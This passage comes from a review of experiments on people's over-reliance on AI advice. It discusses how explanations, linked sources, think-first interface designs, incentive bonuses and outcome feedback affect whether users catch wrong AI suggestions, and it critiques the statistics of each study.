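If a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and the effort −4, the last term is 4/20 = 0.2. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own will then accept the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 60% chance of being right. An explanation that reduced the effort to −1 would raise this threshold to 75%, as would quadrupling the stakes. Relying on the AI too much can therefore make sense for the person deciding, even when it is bad for a patient who bears the consequences.

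Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests found it themselves. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), seeing the route did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, probably because solving the maze took little more effort than checking the route. In large mazes (50 by 50), seeing the route clearly reduced this over-reliance. In medium-sized mazes, the estimate suggested a reduction but was also compatible with no effect.

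The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants saw the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but were tedious to follow. These participants accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those with no explanation.

In an exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were each given. With so few decisions, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 6%, even if all 45 decisions were independent. The blue line is also more than an explanation, because software that can draw it must already be able to locate the AI's error, and could therefore withhold the wrong answer instead.

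Higher stakes reduced over-reliance too. In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. But a 10-cent bonus made no reliable difference in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating task. This may be because the bonus was smaller, or because effort helps less when nobody can work out the right answer.

These studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. However, the researchers made sure that the explanation contained a visible mistake whenever the suggestion was wrong and never when it was right. The results don't show how often real systems' explanations meet this condition.

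### Sources, contradictions and evidence

For factual questions, a link to a source is one of the closest equivalents to a visible route. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. They chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw answers from an invented AI system called Theta, half of which were right. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last row of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

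| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the 8-point gain from sources can't come from people agreeing more often. They must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 3-point gain from explanations is small enough to be due to chance. People who had sources accepted more wrong answers when they also had an explanation, so persuasive explanations may have undone some of the benefit of sources.

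Most participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor sources could do harm, because some participants said that having links at all made an answer more credible.

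Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and they were about different questions from the other nine, so the questions may account for some of the difference. People also seem to check explanations very little, since they accepted most of the wrong answers even when the explanations were contradictory. Participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed most contradictions, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

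People check more when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could click to reveal the two documents the AI had used to reach its verdict. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither.

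| | No written explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation reliably changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, but both made people less likely to open all the evidence. Some participants may have used the written reasons as a summary instead of reading the documents. This saves time if the summary is accurate, but if the AI has misread the evidence, they could miss the mistake.

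Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence protected people from being misled by the explanations. This is plausible, but everyone had the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm it. Participants could also choose to do more research without having to do any, which may be why they used wrong verdicts so much less often than Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a doctoral thesis that reprints this experiment, so it provides no separate evidence about written explanations.)

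### Making people think first

If people skip checking advice, a designer can make it harder to accept without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways to do this. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It explained its suggestions by showing how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The table combines the three think-first designs, which did not differ reliably from one another.

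| Participants who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The think-first designs reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without any AI. When the researchers counted only cases where people also copied the AI's choice of replacement, the drop was smaller (30% to 26%) and not statistically reliable.

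Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of good advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people identified the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the think-first designs and 72% without them. The designs lowered accuracy by 5 points on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right and raised it by 19 points on the quarter where it was wrong, a net gain of about 1 point. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have been about 7 points. Forcing people to think is therefore more useful when the system is less reliable, or when accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

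The researchers also looked at need for cognition, a personality trait measuring how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that the think-first designs helped people high in this trait more. The difference is clearest on the full task, where the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a reliable change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence that one group gained more is weak.

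Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and their trust in the AI and willingness to use the system again were not reliably lower. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could end up with the one that makes the system's mistakes hardest to notice.

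### Paying people to think

Holstein and colleagues tried to make independent thinking worth the effort by paying for it. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment tested only the role of effort.

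One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving a problem themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
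| AI's answer accepted where people usually beat it | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI's answer accepted where it usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve the problem, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Holstein and colleagues conclude that targeted bonuses improve decisions and flat ones make them worse, but both changes in overall accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They report a *t*-value of 5.04 for the gain from targeted bonuses. An effect that small would ordinarily give about 0.5 with 60 people in each group, so the gain could easily be luck. The larger gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but at only a quarter of a standard deviation, it could also be chance in groups of this size.

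The bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but part of this drop did not reflect less reliance on the AI. People could collect a bonus by choosing to solve a problem and then entering the AI's answer, and several admitted to claiming the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. An employer who measured reliance by counting clicks on "accept" would greatly overestimate how much more independent people had become.

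### Explanations with outcome feedback

People who can't spot an AI's error at the time may still learn from outcomes which kinds of explanation to distrust. This may be why explanations helped people deal with the AI's mistakes in Bansal and colleagues' book-review task.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect across the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. They recorded which experimental conditions gave outcome feedback and compared results with and without it. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, and positive numbers indicate synergy.

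| | Number of results | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference between the two is large (0.60 standard deviations), though its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

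That conclusion is too strong, because none of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people received feedback. Only ten included any condition with feedback, so one or two unusual papers could have a large influence on the 24 results. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that were easier to learn. The re-analysis still found the pattern after adjusting for other differences between the studies, such as the type of task, but it could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

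The re-analysis may also understate the effect of feedback. A typical experiment had only 30 cases, and most papers averaged performance across all of them, including early cases where people had learned little. In three studies with records of each decision, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Researchers can randomly assign feedback, and the re-analysis cites an experiment from outside the 74 papers, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, as an example. But feedback doesn't always help, as Sieck and Arkes found in their first experiment. To test the claim about explanations directly, researchers would have to randomly assign both explanations and feedback, then check whether the combination helps people reject wrong advice.

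### A test for a proposed explanation

Designers can judge an explanation by whether it can look different when the advice is wrong and whether users can see the difference. The highlighted routes in large mazes met both conditions. The written directions also differed when the advice was wrong, but following them took so much effort that people missed the mistakes. A fluent argument fails the first condition if the model would produce an equally good one for the opposite answer. A link to a reliable source can meet both conditions, but only if the user opens it.

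An example shows why both questions matter. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A user accepts each answer unless she notices a flaw in its explanation. When she notices one, she works out the answer herself and is right 70% of the time.

| Flaws in the explanations | Flaws she notices | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In 60% of explanations for wrong answers and 10% of those for right ones | All | 86 |
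| The same | Half | 83 |
| In 20% of explanations for wrong answers and 20% of those for right ones | All | 78 |
| She ignores the explanations and accepts everything | None | 80 |

In the first row, she notices 20 flawed explanations, 12 for wrong answers and 8 for right ones. Only 40% of those answers are right, so she does better by replacing them with her own answers. In the third row, the flaws don't help her tell which answers are wrong. She is just as observant as in the first row, but she does worse than if she had never read the explanations.

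Developers can find out which row describes their system by testing it with people who resemble its users. They can show participants equal numbers of right and wrong answers, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of each kind participants accept. If explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, the explanations have only made the system more persuasive.
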